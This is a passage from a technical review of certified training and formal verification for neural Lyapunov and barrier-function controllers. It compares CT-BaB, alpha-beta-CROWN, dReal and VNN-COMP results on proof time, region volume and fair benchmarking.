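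The simpler rule is to cut the longest side, but for the quadrotor this means comparing metres with radians per second. In an experiment in the 2024 version, the choice of rule had a large effect on the full-state 2D quadrotor. The table compares CT-BaB with a run that cut the longest side and a run that kept a fine grid fixed throughout training.

| Training method | Subregions at the end | Share proved | Share proved, leaving out subregions outside S | Final proof | Volume of S |
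|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-BaB | 34.1 million | 88.18% | 86.95% | succeeded | 54.39 |
| Fixed grid | 64.9 million | 99.95% | 38.29% | failed | 0.08 |
| Cut the longest side | 20.5 million | 90.05% | 55.62% | failed | 0.0095 |

The fixed grid has by far the highest share of subregions proved, but the result is nearly useless because S had shrunk to about 0.003% of the region of interest. Almost every subregion passed only because V was above ρ there. The share proved is therefore informative only alongside the size of S. When Shi and colleagues gave the region term more weight, training with either alternative rule no longer converged, and the gradient search found many counterexamples.

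The experiment covers only the quadrotor, where certified bounds alone were not enough, even with almost twice as many subregions as CT-BaB used.

Shi and colleagues also plotted where the cuts ended up. Most subregions had at least one state variable close to its value at the target, which they attribute to the small values of V in those areas.

### How many subregions training produced

In the 2024 version, splitting began after 100 training steps and continued on the quadrotor until step 5,000. The table gives the result for each system. The "proved" column is the share of final subregions that linear bounds proved without further splitting.

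| System | Subregions at the start | Subregions at the end | Proved | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque limit | 58,080 | 68,686 | 100% | 6 min |
| Pendulum, small torque limit | 58,080 | 657,043 | 100% | 32 min |
| Path tracking, large limit | 40,400 | 7,586,381 | 94.95% | 17 min |
| Path tracking, small limit | 40,400 | 222,831 | 99.97% | 16 min |
| 2D quadrotor, full state | 46,336 | 34,092,930 | 88.18% | 107 min |

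On the quadrotor, training split the starting subregions into about 740 times as many. About four million of these were still unproved when training ended. The final verifier split those further and completed the proof.

The 2026 version added the eight-variable lidar quadrotor, the hardest system in the paper. Training started with 44,032 subregions and ended with about 20 million. Across all systems in that version, linear bounds were enough to verify between 94% and 99.999% of the final subregions without more splitting.

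A uniform grid of twenty million subregions in eight dimensions would cut each variable into only about eight slices, so nearly all the benefit depends on cutting where the bounds are loose.

### Separating the training from the loaded subregions

After training, Shi and colleagues start the verifier from the final subregions, so it doesn't have to split the whole region from scratch. The main reported speed-ups combine the effect of this starting point with the effect of certified training on the networks. The table separates the two effects, using the counterexample-trained networks of Yang and colleagues as the baseline.

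| 2D quadrotor | Baseline | CT-BaB, subregions not loaded | CT-BaB, subregions loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 1.1 hours | 144 s | 49 s |
| Lidar | 8.9 hours | over 12 hours | 0.8 hours |

On the full-state quadrotor, certified training made verification about 27 times as fast, and loading then sped it up by a further factor of about 3.

The lidar quadrotor shows the reverse. Without the loaded subregions, the proof took longer than the baseline's, so the published elevenfold speed-up depends entirely on loading. But the new proof covers a region 164 times as large, and no run verified both pairs of networks over regions of equal size, so the longer time does not show that training made the networks harder to verify.

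Loading the old subregions shortened the lidar proof by a factor of at least 15 with the networks held fixed, making this the most cleanly isolated effect in the paper. The speedup comes from the subregions rather than the controller, so an engineer who receives only the weights faces the longer proof. So does one who has to repeat the proof after a change to the physical model, unless the old subregions still fit.

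The toy example suggests why loading matters so much. Once training has cut a subregion small enough to pass, the certified loss stops pushing the weights to pass on anything larger. The networks may therefore be easy to verify on the training subregions but hard to verify on a coarser set. The verifier also chooses its cuts by a different rule than training does. Applying the loss-based rule to counterexample-trained networks would show how much of the factor of 15 comes from the choice of rule.

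Loading subregions does not weaken the proof, provided the verifier proves each one again and together they cover the region of interest. Halving a subregion leaves no gap, so the subregions cover the whole region if the code is correct. Coverage should still be tested, because a coding error in the work of Wu and colleagues made their verifier check only part of the box. Halving also creates no overlaps, so a simple test is whether the volumes of the subregions add up to the volume of the whole region, as they should.

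The 27-fold speed-up on the full-state quadrotor may also overstate the effect of training. In the 2024 version, which did not load subregions, Shi and colleagues reported 11.5 minutes for this proof and the same 1.1 hours for the baseline. The verified region has a volume of 54.39 in both versions. Two separate training runs are unlikely to agree to four digits, so the networks are probably the same, and a change in the verifier or its settings probably explains the drop from 11.5 minutes to 144 seconds. If nobody timed the baseline again with the faster setup, the speed-up due to training is closer to 6-fold than 27-fold.

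The quadrotor proofs in the 2024 version also used κ = 0, following Yang and colleagues, so the verifier only had to show that V does not increase.

The systems with two state variables are a poor test of verification time. In the 2024 version, the pendulum proofs took 32 and 26 seconds, compared with 33 and 25 for the baseline, and the path-tracking proofs took 31 and 27 seconds, compared with 39 and 34. Shi and colleagues explain that starting the verifier takes up much of the time on such easy problems.

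No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments. The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues recommends certified training and reports a fivefold speed-up on the 2D quadrotor, but that figure matches the 2024 result, and two of the tutorial's authors also worked on CT-BaB.

### Differences from certified training for images

For an image classifier, certified training bounds the network's outputs over a small box containing every allowed change to the pixels of a training image. It then minimises the classification loss for the worst outputs that the bounds permit. Some images will still fail verification, and researchers report the share that passes as the certified accuracy.

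A Lyapunov proof cannot partly succeed, because one unproved subregion inside S leaves the whole claim unproved. The expression to bound is also more complicated, because it includes the physics and V as well as the controller.

The control problem has the advantage that training can split a Lyapunov subregion whenever its bound is too loose, because nothing fixes the subregion's size. For an image classifier, the robustness requirement sets the size of the box around each image, so training has to make the network's bounds tight enough for that size. Splitting subregions works because the state has few variables. Shi and colleagues expect it to become inefficient as the number of variables grows, and they suggest splitting on the networks' units instead, as verifiers for image classifiers often do.

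*BernBRS* (2026) also applies certified training to a controller, but the controller learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The proof concerns backward reachability, which means finding the states from which the system can reach a given set. The usual certified loss needs a correct class label for each input, and PPO has none. *BernBRS* therefore uses interval bounds to compute a range for each action over a small box around each observed state, and adds a penalty on the width of that range to the training loss.

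In the toy example, the width of the action's interval on a subregion from a to b is (1 + p + q)(b − a). Penalizing this width shrinks p and q at the same rate, which removes the cancelling weights directly, whereas the bound on the violation mostly raised the gain. The penalty also shrinks the weight the controller needs, so the reward has to keep the controller from becoming too weak. A Lyapunov method could use both terms, so that the violation bound keeps the gain from falling while the width penalty removes looseness.

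### Verification in the loop for barrier functions

A related line of work concerns safety. A control barrier function h is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge. The proof shows that at every allowed state some allowed action u satisfies

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + γh(x) ≥ 0,

where f is the system's motion without control, g here is the effect of the action and γ is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall, but ever more slowly as the state nears the edge, so the system can always stay inside. It does not show that the system settles anywhere.

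*Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2023) puts a branch-and-bound verifier inside the training loop for the barrier function h. Every 20 epochs, the verifier covers the state space with boxes and computes bounds on h, on its gradient and on the system's motion. It then combines these bounds as if the three quantities could vary independently, which is simple but loses precision. It splits boxes that fail until their half-width is 0.005 or less, and the centres of those that still fail are added to the training data.

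The bounds therefore determine where to train but do not appear in the loss, which is the main difference from CT-BaB. A box can fail simply because its bounds are loose, even though the condition holds at its centre. Training on that centre does not directly penalise the looseness. The loss does include a small margin of 0.05, which leaves some room for loose bounds.

After 200 epochs of training on a fixed data set for a pendulum, a denser test still found violations. When the researchers resumed training with the verifier in the loop, the proof succeeded after 240 epochs in total, and the whole run took 1,214 seconds. With the same loss but an SMT solver in place of the bounds, 100 rounds took 5,312 seconds and produced no proof. The paper reports 0.004 seconds per counterexample for the new method and 1.34 seconds for the solver. That comparison favours the new method because it counts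 the centres of unproved boxes as counterexamples, and these may not violate the condition.

The researchers suggest bounding the system's motion with either Taylor expansions or sampling. Sampling can miss the extremes, so only the Taylor version would give a proof. The pendulum has only two state variables, and h is trained without a neural controller, so the result is better evidence for training with a verifier in the loop than for joint training.

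Later work has mostly not used the verifier during training. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) extends linear bounds to the gradients of h but treats their use in training as out of scope. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains a controller jointly with a storage function, which plays the role of V for systems under disturbances. α,β-CROWN is used only after training, to search by bisection for the largest sublevel set it can prove. The paper runs the same search on the initial controller and storage function, and compares joint training with training the storage function alone. These comparisons show how training changed the certified region, but not whether a loss on the verifier's bounds would have enlarged it further.

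## Running the final proof and responding when it fails

Researchers have to run a full proof once the weights are final, whatever loss they trained on. For the networks in this literature, the proof has taken from three seconds to more than two days, and a first attempt often fails.

### Submitting the condition as one computation

Yang and colleagues give alpha-beta-CROWN the whole condition as a single computation graph, a list of operations that each take their inputs from earlier ones. The graph takes the state x and computes the action, the next state and V at both states. It ends with the quantities that the condition restricts, which are the change in V, the gap between V and ρ, and the next state's distance from each face of the box. For a controller that sees only sensor readings, the graph also contains the observer and computes the physics twice, once from the true state and once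 from the estimate.

Keeping everything in one graph lets linear bounds cancel terms that depend on the same state. Take the system x(t+1) = x + 0.1u under u = −x, with V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.05, on the piece from 0.5 to 0.6. The next state is 0.9x, so the condition is 0.9x − 0.95x ≤ 0, and the left side is at most −0.025. A verifier that bounded V at the two states separately would subtract the smallest value of the second term, 0.475, from the largest value of the first, 0.54. This gives a bound of 0.065, so the piece would fail verification.

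### Searching for the largest provable threshold

Training gives an estimate of ρ, but the largest threshold that the verifier can prove may be higher or lower. Yang and colleagues find it by bisection:

1. Run the verifier at the estimate.
2. If the proof succeeds, multiply ρ by a fixed factor until a run fails. If it fails, divide ρ by the factor until a run succeeds.
3. Try the midpoint between the highest ρ that passed and the lowest that failed, and repeat until the two are within a chosen tolerance.

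This works because a smaller ρ only removes states from the condition, so a proof for one ρ also covers every smaller one.

If the gap after step 2 is w, step 3 takes log₂(w/tolerance) runs, rounded up. Suppose the estimate is 1, the factor is 1.2, the tolerance is 0.01 and the largest provable threshold is 0.87. The first run fails at 1, the second succeeds at 0.833, and five midpoint runs follow. That makes seven runs in total, compared with ten for a tolerance of 0.001.

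Three of those seven runs fail. A failed run ends early if the verifier finds a counterexample, but continues to its time limit if the bounds are merely too loose. It is not stated whether the published times, such as 8.9 hours for the lidar quadrotor, cover one run or the whole search.

A fine tolerance on ρ also adds little volume. For a quadratic V whose sublevel set fits inside the box, the volume of S is proportional to ρ^(n/2), where n is the number of state variables. With eight variables, raising ρ by the last half percent adds about 2% to the volume and can take another full run.

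### Adjusting the thresholds during one run

Li and colleagues avoid the repeated runs. They prove the decrease condition in the ring where V lies between c₁ and c₂, and their verifier works through the pieces of the box in batches. In each batch, it picks one or more pieces it cannot prove, usually just the one with the worst bound, and searches them for a counterexample. If it finds one, it moves the nearer threshold just past the value of V at that state, which puts the counterexample outside the ring. It then halves the unproved pieces and continues. The run succeeds when no pieces remain and fails if c₁ meets c₂.

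Pieces that have already passed stay proved, because narrowing the ring only removes states where the condition must hold. Bisection could also save work by keeping the pieces proved at a higher ρ, much as Shi and colleagues start their verifier from the subregions left over from training.

The thresholds move only when the search finds a counterexample. If the condition holds but the bounds are loose, the verifier keeps splitting at the same c₁ and c₂, whereas bisection with a time limit would return a smaller ρ. A violation in the middle of the ring also greatly weakens the guarantee. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.99, a counterexample at V = 0.4 raises c₁ to just above 0.4, and the proof then doesn't cover convergence below that level. This does not seem to have happened on the seven systems that Li and colleagues fully verified, where c₁ ended between 0.007 and 0.022 and c₂ between 0.95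 and 0.99.

### Bounding derivatives in continuous time

In continuous time, the graph must also contain the gradient of V. The chain rule gives this gradient in terms of the weights and the derivative of each unit's activation. For the sigmoid s(z), the derivative is s(z)(1 − s(z)), a bell-shaped curve that peaks at 0.25 when z = 0. The derivative of tanh has a similar shape.

alpha-beta-CROWN could already bound such a curve as a chain of simpler operations, but the result is loose. If z lies between −1 and 1, the sigmoid's derivative lies between 0.197 and 0.25. Interval arithmetic treats s and 1 − s as unrelated numbers between 0.269 and 0.731, and returns 0.072 to 0.534. Linear bounds on the product do better, but the best they can give is 0.197 to 0.303, which is twice the true width.

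Li and colleagues bound the bell curve directly:

- On the central hump, the curve is concave, so the chord between the two ends of the range lies below it and any tangent lies above it.
- On the tails, the curve is convex, so the chord lies above and the tangent below.
- When the range covers part of the hump and part of a tail, they use a tangent or the chord, depending on where a tangent drawn from one end of the range touches the curve.

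In the example, the range from −1 to 1 lies on the hump. The chord is constant at 0.197 and the tangent at z = 0 is constant at 0.25, so these bounds match the true range exactly, but the bounds on the product of the gradient and the physics remain loose. Wei and colleagues use Taylor-based bounds for the same condition.

The table compares the extended verifier with dReal.

| System | dReal | alpha-beta-CROWN | Ratio |
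|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 39,265 s | 3.9 s | 10,000 |
| Double integrator | 359 s | 3.0 s | 120 |
| Pendulum, large torque | 1,480 s | 3.6 s | 410 |
| Pendulum, small torque | 1,709 s | 3.9 s | 430 |
| Path tracking, large limit | 114 s | 3.8 s | 30 |
| Path tracking, small limit | 142 s | 3.7 s | 39 |
| Cartpole | no result | 76,443 s | |

The paper describes alpha-beta-CROWN's speedup over dReal as 40 to 10,000 times, although its own times give a minimum of 30. Each time comes from a single example. For the two-variable systems, alpha-beta-CROWN always takes three to four seconds, while the dReal times differ by a factor of more than 300. Fixed start-up time probably accounts for most of those three to four seconds. If so, the ratios mainly reflect how hard each system is for dReal. The cartpole, with only two more state variables, took alpha-beta-CROWN about 20,000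 times as long as the others.

### How much of a speed-up comes from the verifier

Yang and colleagues ran alpha-beta-CROWN on already trained models from Wu and colleagues' code and compared its run times with those of Wu and colleagues' verifier, which uses a mixed-integer solver.

| System | State variables | Mixed-integer verifier | alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 7.8 s | 11.3 s |
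| Path tracking | 2 | 13.3 s | 11.7 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | 448 s | 129 s |
| PVTOL | 6 | 1,935 s | 217 s |

The weights are the same in both columns, so none of the difference comes from training. alpha-beta-CROWN was slower on the pendulum because its start-up took most of the 11.3 seconds. It was 3.5 times as fast on the cartpole and 8.9 times as fast on PVTOL, though both PVTOL runs covered only part of the intended box because of an error in Wu and colleagues' code.

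Bound propagation may not account for all of these gains, because the second column also uses the single-step condition. Running both verifiers on both conditions would separate the two effects. Wu and colleagues' verifier already bounded the physics with alpha-beta-CROWN, so the comparison shows the effect of replacing only part of the older method.

Even so, a speed-up of 3.5 to 8.9 times without any change to the controller is in the same range as the lower estimate of about 6 times for certified training on the 2D quadrotor. So when a paper changes both the training and the verifier, readers cannot attribute a gain of this size to either change.

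Verifiers also improve from year to year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the alpha-beta-CROWN team's description of a new procedure, Clip-and-Verify. It cuts away the parts of a piece that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the bounds on the hidden layers. The team says this can reduce both the problem size and the running time of Lyapunov proofs by more than half, but gives no table of results to support the claim.

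### The Lyapunov benchmark in the verification competition

VNN-COMP runs every tool on hardware of equal cost, so it is a more even test than a comparison by one tool's developers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes LSNC-ReLU, a Lyapunov benchmark that the alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed. The team trained a controller and V for the 2D quadrotor with CT-BaB, and replaced the physical equations with a shallow ReLU network fitted to them, which leaves ReLU as the only nonlinear operation. Each instance sets a random ring, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, and the tool must prove the Lyapunov condition there or find a counterexample.

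The 2026 benchmark had 80 instances. The competition caps a benchmark's combined time limits at six hours, so the limit can average at most 4.5 minutes per instance.

| Tool | Instances proved | Counterexamples found | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agate, an early-stage tool, also received eight penalties for wrong results. The other eight tools in the competition do not appear in the benchmark's results. Vibecheck comes from Stony Brook University, so its agreement with alpha-beta-CROWN on the totals provides some check on both tools.

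PyRAT's zero is surprising because the tool proved all 139 true properties in a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. One possible explanation is that CT-BaB minimises the linear bounds that alpha-beta-CROWN computes, so its networks may be easy to verify mainly with tools that use that kind of bound. PyRAT and NNV describe sets of states in other ways. The benchmark with the CT-BaB networks has no matching networks trained only on counterexamples, so its results cannot confirm this.

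The competition ranked seven tools in 2025 and thirteen in 2026. Neither year awarded points for speed, so the scores reflect only what a tool can solve within the time limit. The main change for Lyapunov proofs was a stricter rule for counterexamples. Previous competitions accepted a counterexample that violated the property only within a numerical tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the input had to satisfy its limits exactly. A counterexample whose output fell short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁴ still earned points but could no longer overrule another tool's proof.

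That tolerance is large for a Lyapunov condition, which states near the target satisfy by far less.

### When the verifier finds a counterexample

If a proof fails, the pieces the verifier could not prove usually show why. For each piece, it helps to record its range of V, its distance from the target and whether a search inside it finds a violation.

An engineer should first evaluate the condition directly at the counterexample, using the original equations. If V is well below ρ at that state and does not decrease, a better verifier cannot help. Wu and colleagues, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli, add these counterexamples to the training set and resume training. A different form of V may also help, as the PLNet did for Ledesma Martin and Pauli.

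Sometimes new counterexamples keep appearing however long training continues. Yang and colleagues got past this problem on the 2D quadrotor by switching to the single-step condition. Starting with a smaller box is another option. On the 3D quadrotor, Li and colleagues gave up on the proof and instead reported that more than a million simulated trajectories converged, which is much weaker evidence than a proof.

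A different kind of counterexample is a state where V falls but the next state leaves the box. In this case, the controller may be working properly and the box may be too small. Lowering ρ removes these states, and so can using a larger box, such as the one Li and colleagues derive from simulations.

### When time runs out without a counterexample

A timeout means either that the bounds are too loose or that the search missed a violation. Searching again inside the unproved pieces is the test that takes the least compute. If it finds no violation and the number of unproved pieces is falling, a longer run may finish the proof. If the number is still growing after many rounds of splitting, more time is unlikely to be enough.

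If the bounds are loose, an engineer can retrain with a weight penalty, as Yang and colleagues do, or on the bounds, as Shi and colleagues do. The engineer can also use a simpler V, choose a box that S mostly fills, or prove a weaker claim, as Li and colleagues did for the 2D quadrotor. Tightening the bounds on one operation, such as the derivative of tanh, requires no retraining.

Retraining takes the most time but may be the only remedy if the looseness comes from the controller's weights.

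### When only pieces near the target fail

When bounds are loose, the proof fails first near the target, but a real violation there can look the same. Suppose V(x) = x² and κ = 0.1 for the system x(t+1) = x + 0.1u, and the controller's gain drops to 0.3 within 0.01 of the target. The controller violates the decrease condition there, but by at most about 0.000004, which a search with a coarse tolerance would ignore.

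For a quadratic V(x) = xᵀPx, with x measured from the target, a short calculation can show whether a failure near the target is a real violation or a result of the verifier's loose bounds. Close to the target, the controlled system behaves like x(t+1) = Ax for some matrix A. If every eigenvalue of (1 − κ)P − AᵀPA is positive, the condition holds in some neighbourhood of the target, and the verifier's bounds are the problem. If any eigenvalue is negative, there are counterexamples arbitrarily close to the target. When a ReLU unit switches exactly at the target, each linear piece that meets there needs its own check.

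If the calculation fails for the chosen κ, it may pass for a smaller one. In the example, V still falls by about 6% per step near the target, so κ = 0.05 would work without retraining. The guaranteed convergence rate would then be slower.

If the calculation passes, the networks can stay as they are, and the verifier can cut through the target, test a small box around it separately, or leave out a small sublevel set. In Li and colleagues' examples for their seven fully verified systems, the omitted set was at most 0.08% of the region of attraction, and 0.003% for the cartpole.

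### When only pieces at the edge of the sublevel set fail

If V is close to ρ on every unproved piece, the usual remedy is to lower ρ, which both bisection and the adjustable thresholds do automatically. For a quadratic V with S inside the box, lowering ρ by 10% removes 10% of the area of S with two state variables and 27% of its volume with six.

When the loss is too large, training can instead resume with more states from around the edge. Training with a slightly larger ρ than the one to be proved would leave a margin there, just as training with a larger κ leaves a margin on the decrease.

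## Measuring whether verification became easier

Verification time depends on the verifier, the machine and the size of the region as well as on the networks, so a faster proof alone does not show that training made the networks easier to verify. These conditions are rarely all the same in two papers, and the measures differ too. The table lists the main measures in papers from 2019 to 2026, with the largest system in each and the kind of evidence behind it.

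| Source | Measures | Largest system, in state variables |
|---|---|---|
| *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019) | Region size relative to LQR | 6, with slightly relaxed conditions |
| Dai and colleagues (2021) | Time for training and solving together, timeouts | 12, proof for a fitted model of the physics |
| Wu and colleagues (2023) | Total time, success rate, region size | 4, after a correction from 6 |
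| Yang and colleagues (2024) | Proof time, plots of the region | 8, of which 4 are estimation errors |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Region volume with its spread, success rate, training time, example proof times | 4 for the full proof, 12 in simulation |
| Shi and colleagues (2026) | Proof time, region volume, training time, pieces visited, share proved without more splitting | 8, of which 4 are estimation errors |
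| Wei and colleagues (2026) | Proof time with its spread, success rate, region as a share of the box | 8, proof of convergence to a neighbourhood |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) | Verifier rounds, time per training phase, certified area | 2 |

The number of state variables is the easiest figure to compare but the least informative. It doesn't reflect how reliable a result is or the size of the box, which for the eight-variable lidar quadrotor extends only 10 cm above and below the target height. Yang and colleagues say that *Neural Lyapunov Control* had errors and reproducibility problems on systems with more than two state variables.

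### Proof time, pieces visited and the share proved

Proof time is how long an engineer waits for verification, but it depends heavily on hardware. Wei and colleagues ran the same verifier on one PC's processor and on its graphics card. With no change in training, the graphics card cut the time to prove the decrease condition from 89 to 13 seconds on the cartpole and from 1.9 hours to 506 seconds on the 2D quadrotor, which is 7 to 14 times faster. The two took about the same time on the pendulum, and the graphics card was slower on the unicycle.

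The number of pieces the verifier visits depends much less on the machine than running time does. Shi and colleagues report this count alongside the share of training subregions that linear bounds prove without more splitting. The last column here is the number of pieces visited divided by the number of unproved subregions.

| System | Subregions after training | Proved without splitting | Unproved | Pieces visited | Pieces per unproved subregion |
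|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTOL | 19.0 million | 95.6% | 0.84 million | 41 million | 49 |
| 2D quadrotor, full state | 29.0 million | 95.6% | 1.28 million | 154 million | 121 |
| 2D quadrotor, lidar | 20.4 million | 94.0% | 1.23 million | 2.7 billion | 2,240 |

The share proved is almost the same in all three rows, but each unproved subregion needed about 46 times as many pieces for the lidar quadrotor as for PVTOL. A high share proved is therefore a poor guide to how long the rest will take. The share can also be high because the region has collapsed, as happened with the fixed grid in the CT-BaB experiments.

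The piece count is also an incomplete measure. On the pendulum with the large torque limit, the verifier visited 12 pieces, although training had left 68,686 subregions to cover. The count evidently leaves out subregions that training had already made small enough to pass. The work per piece also varies between systems. The published times imply about 3 million pieces a second for the full-state quadrotor and 1 million for the lidar version, which has a larger computation graph. Piece counts are most useful for comparing two sets of networks for the same system, with the same verifier and the same starting pieces.

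### Converting region volumes

Shi and colleagues estimate a region's volume by laying a grid over the box and multiplying the share of grid points inside the region by the box's volume.

Volume ratios exaggerate differences when there are many variables. If a region grows by the same factor w in each of n variables, its volume grows by a factor of wⁿ, so a volume ratio r corresponds to an average widening by a factor of r^(1/n) per variable. The table converts the published volumes this way, using the boxes of Shi and colleagues.

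| System | State variables | Share of box, Yang and colleagues | Share of box, Shi and colleagues | Volume ratio | Widening per variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 42% | 88% | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 33% | 79% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Path tracking, large limit | 2 | 51% | 58% | 1.1 | 1.07 |
| Path tracking, small limit | 2 | 29% | 39% | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 27% | 52% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
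| 2D quadrotor, full state | 6 | 0.06% | 1.0% | 16.5 | 1.6 |
| 2D quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 0.0007% | 0.11% | 164 | 1.9 |

By this measure, the full-state quadrotor gained about as much as the small-torque pendulum, although their volume ratios differ by a factor of seven. The largest gain claimed in this literature is for the quadrotor region of Li and colleagues, which has 149,000 times the volume of the best earlier one but is about 7 times as wide in each variable. Their cartpole region is about 4 times as wide.

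For the lidar quadrotor, the widening is an average over eight variables, four of which are estimation errors, and the volume does not show which variables grew. If all of the growth were in the errors, the region would include errors 3.6 times as large but no more physical states than before.

The share of the box also needs converting to a distance. The ellipsoid of a quadratic V fills at most 8% of a six-variable box if it fits inside, so 1% is larger than it sounds. An ellipsoid with the box's proportions would reach 71% of the way to each face if it filled 1% of the box, and 44% if it filled the baseline's 0.06%.

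Grid estimates also become coarse in high dimensions. With ten points per variable, an eight-variable grid has 100 million points, and only about 670 of them would fall in the baseline's lidar region. Shi and colleagues do not state their grid's resolution.

### Adding the training time

Certified training shifts work from the proof to training, so proof time alone makes it look better than it is. Shi and colleagues reran Yang and colleagues' released code to time its training, and they list the total times for both methods. The CT-BaB proofs in this comparison start from the subregions saved during training.

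| System | Yang and colleagues: training | Proof | Total | CT-BaB: training | Proof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.4 min | 33 s | 8.9 min | 1.7 min | 1.8 s | 1.7 min |
| Pendulum, angle only | 7.3 min | 94 s | 8.8 min | 11.8 min | 5.3 s | 11.9 min |
| Path tracking | 12.4 min | 39 s | 13.1 min | 3.3 min | 3.0 s | 3.4 min |
| 2D quadrotor, full state | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 1.24 h | 1.5 h | 49 s | 1.51 h |
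| 2D quadrotor, lidar | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 9.02 h | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 2.8 h |

On the full-state quadrotor, the proof ran 80 times as fast, but total time rose by about a fifth. On the lidar quadrotor, the proof took nearly all of the baseline's time, so making it 11 times as fast cut total time to less than a third.

The total counts one proof per trained network. If the full-state quadrotor needs two proofs, for example because the engineer tries two values of ρ, the total is 2.3 hours for the baseline and still about 1.5 hours for CT-BaB. Total time is the more useful comparison for a team that retrains before every proof, but proof time matters more if the team trains once and proves often.

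Neither total includes tuning. Finding the largest workable target size for CT-BaB's region presumably takes several runs, and Yang and colleagues suggest using bisection to find the largest workable factor for their ρ.

### Differences between the two papers

Shi and colleagues say that their systems follow earlier work, but the two papers describe some of them differently. For the full-state quadrotor, Yang and colleagues use a box that allows tilts of up to a quarter turn, while Shi and colleagues allow half a turn, which doubles the box's volume. For the lidar quadrotor, Yang and colleagues describe a sensor with six rays, and Shi and colleagues describe one with four. Yang and colleagues list leaky ReLU units for every network, while the controllers of Shi and colleagues use plain ReLU. Some of these may be differences in reporting rather than in the actual setups, since Shi and colleagues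 follow the released code, which they say differs slightly from the paper.

The mismatch is more serious for the pendulum whose controller sees only the angle. Yang and colleagues list a box with a volume of 2.5 for it, but Shi and colleagues report that Yang's method verified a region of 6.26, which is too large to fit inside that box. The released model may come from a larger box. Yang and colleagues used one with a volume of 23.4, the same box that Shi and colleagues use, but for a pendulum with about four times the torque. Alternatively, Shi and colleagues may have counted grid points over their own box, including states that the original proof never covered. Either way, the published claim that the region doubled is unreliable.

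Neither paper states its hardware, and the large-torque pendulum results are another sign that the setup changed between the 2024 and 2026 versions of the CT-BaB paper. Both versions end with exactly 68,686 subregions, so they probably describe the same training run. But the reported training time fell from 6 minutes to 1.7, and the proof time without loaded subregions fell from 32 seconds to 12. A faster machine or newer software would explain both changes. The baseline's proof times are identical to those Yang and colleagues published in 2024, so the baseline's totals may combine a training time from the new setup with a proof time from an old one.

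The quadrotor's region has the same volume in both versions, but training ended with 34.1 million subregions in one and 29.0 million in the other, so it is harder to say how much of the faster proof came from the setup.

Start-up time also obscures the differences on the two-variable systems. One confound puts CT-BaB at a disadvantage, because its networks had to pass verification over more states, including states farther from the target.

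### One released model or several runs

Comparisons of proof time usually use one trained model per system. Li and colleagues instead trained each earlier method five times with different random seeds. The table lists the average regions from those runs next to the regions of the single models that Shi and colleagues compared. Each percentage is the share of the five runs that succeeded.

| System | Yang and colleagues: single model | Five runs | Shi and colleagues: single model | Five runs |
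|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 239 | 71 ± 12 (100%) | 505 | 488 ± 59 (80%) |
| Pendulum, small torque | 187 | 217 ± 6 (60%) | 458 | 306 ± 49 (40%) |
| Path tracking, large limit | 18.3 | 24.1 ± 0.3 (100%) | 20.8 | 15.3 ± 8.9 (60%) |
| Path tracking, small limit | 10.5 | 14.9 ± 0.2 (100%) | 14.0 | 12.5 ± 6.5 (100%) |
| 2D quadrotor, full state | 3.3 | 2.3 ± 0.5 (100%) | 54.4 | 44.5 ± 18.4 (80%) |

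CT-BaB does better on every system when single models are compared. Over five runs, however, the counterexample method certified larger regions on average for path tracking and varied far less. CT-BaB still does better on the quadrotor, with an average ratio of 19 instead of 16.5. A released model is not necessarily its method's best. The pendulum model of Yang and colleagues has more than three times the average area of the new runs, but their path-tracking models have smaller areas than average.

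These reruns are limited evidence because Li and colleagues were testing a competing method and used the 2024 version of CT-BaB. They also checked the quadrotor regions only by gradient search and give no proof times for the rerun models.

Failed runs also add to the training time that a user should expect. Shi and colleagues report 49 minutes of training for CT-BaB on the cartpole, where it succeeded in one of five runs. If failed runs take as long as successful ones, a success takes about four hours on average. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate, though, since a method that works 80% of the time has about a one in three chance of succeeding in all five.

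Leaving out failures distorts average times in the same way. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, dReal took an average of about 989 seconds to prove the pendulum's decrease condition in two of four runs, and the other two passed the one-hour limit. Counting those two at one hour each raises the average to at least 2,290 seconds. For a third-order system, the listed time of about 107 seconds comes from the only run that finished.

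### What a fair test would look like

A fair test of a training choice, such as whether the loss includes a weight penalty, would change only that choice. Both sets of networks should have the same sizes and activations, and be tested with the same physics, actuator limits, sensors, box and required rate of decrease κ. Verification should use the same machine and the same verifier version, settings and starting pieces. Each training variant needs several random seeds, a time limit fixed in advance and a count of every failure.

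Training can rescale V, so the same ρ can give regions of different sizes, and the test should match the regions instead. The simplest way is to lower ρ for the networks with the larger region until the volumes agree, then time the proof again. For a quadratic V, volume scales with ρ^(n/2), so the lidar networks of Shi and colleagues would match the baseline's volume at 0.28 times their ρ, and the full-state networks at 0.39 times, without new training. Regions of equal volume can still have different shapes, so a stricter test would also require both to contain the same reference set of starting states.

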